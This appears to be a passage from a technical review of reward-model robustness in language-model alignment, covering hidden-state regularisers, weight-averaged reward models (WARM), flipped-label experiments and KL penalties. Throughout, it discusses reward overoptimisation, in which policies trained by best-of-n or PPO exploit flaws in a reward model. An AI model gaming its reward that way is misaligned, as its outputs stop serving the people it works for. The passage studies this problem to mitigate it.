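The gains were largest on HHH-Alignment, whose prompts and responses differ from the training data. With ten times as many labels, the method still raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4 to 79.8 per cent, but the gain on data from the training source shrank to about one point. Freezing the features gave the lowest accuracy on the training source, so the features need to change somewhat during training.

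Yang and colleagues also tested flipped labels. They used a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 20,000 pairs, then reversed 25 per cent of the labels at random. They used the reward models trained on these labels for best-of-n sampling, with up to 405 responses per prompt, and for PPO. With the text-generation loss, the gold reward rose by more than one point and did not fall back significantly. Most of the other reward models led to more severe overoptimisation than with clean labels.

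A flipped label also affects the added loss, which then trains the model to reproduce the worse response. This probably does little harm, because that response is still fluent text and can help preserve the language features. The method seems to make the wrong label harder to memorise, but it does not identify or correct it. It would offer less protection against a bias that the reward model can learn from general features such as length. Yang and colleagues caution that random flips may not represent real annotation errors.

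Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, also trace overoptimisation to the hidden states, mainly to an excessive spread in their size. Their regulariser improved reward models with eight billion parameters by more than 5 per cent on complex preference tasks. A policy trained with one of these models gained 7 per cent in AlpacaEval 2 win rate while writing responses 40 per cent shorter. These results concern how well reward models generalise, not flipped labels.

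### Averaging the weights of reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, which produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one reward model. The models must share the same pretraining so that their weights stay close enough for the average to be a working network. They differ in the order of their training data and in settings such as the learning rate.

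Averaging weights may also reduce memorisation. To fit a wrong label, a reward model must rely on an incidental detail of the response, and different training runs are likely to pick up different details. Useful features, such as whether a summary covers the main point, should appear in most runs.

In the team's simplified two-layer model, a feature affects the score only if the first layer detects it and the second layer uses it. If a share p of runs learn the feature, averaging many models' scores gives it a strength of p. Averaging their weights multiplies its strength by p in each layer, giving p². For M models, the average strength works out at p² + p(1 − p)/M:

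| Method | Feature learned in 90% of runs | Feature learned in 10% of runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 0.900 | 0.100 | 9 |
| Average the weights of 2 models | 0.855 | 0.055 | 16 |
| Average the weights of 6 models | 0.825 | 0.025 | 33 |
| Average the weights of very many models | 0.810 | 0.010 | 81 |

To test this, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25 per cent of the labels in the TL;DR summarisation data, which an AI judge had originally labelled. Weight-averaged models reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than score ensembles did. They did slightly worse on correctly labelled training pairs but better on summaries written by other models, as expected if they had memorised less. But averaging recovered little of the accuracy lost to the swapped labels. In the main example, swapping lowered accuracy on the other models' summaries from about 76 to 71 per cent, and averaging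 two models recovered less than one point.

The benefits were clearer when the reward models guided a policy. With swapped labels, averaging the weights of two models worked better than averaging their scores or using a single model, in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Averaging the weights of six models worked better still. These comparisons used scores from a larger reward model. The paper's headline result, a 79.4 per cent win rate over a policy trained with the best single reward model, comes from clean labels.

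The KL penalty was still needed with averaging. Every policy in the reinforcement learning tests eventually overoptimised, though later when more models were averaged. On clean labels, the best KL weight was lower for the averaged model than for a single one, as Eisenstein and colleagues had found for score ensembles. The team used a KL weight of 0.003 in the main experiments with clean labels and 0.01 in those with swapped labels. They compared weights only on clean labels, so the experiments do not show whether swapped labels made a stronger penalty worthwhile.

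In Coste and colleagues' experiments, averaged scores beat single models at the same rate of flipped labels, so Ramé and colleagues' claim that averaging scores fails to improve robustness to noisy labels seems too strong. Averaging cancels random differences between models, even if the average influence of memorised labels remains.

Weight averaging leaves only one score, so a developer cannot lower the reward where the models disagree, which a score ensemble allows. Both methods keep any bias that most of the models share, such as a preference for long summaries.
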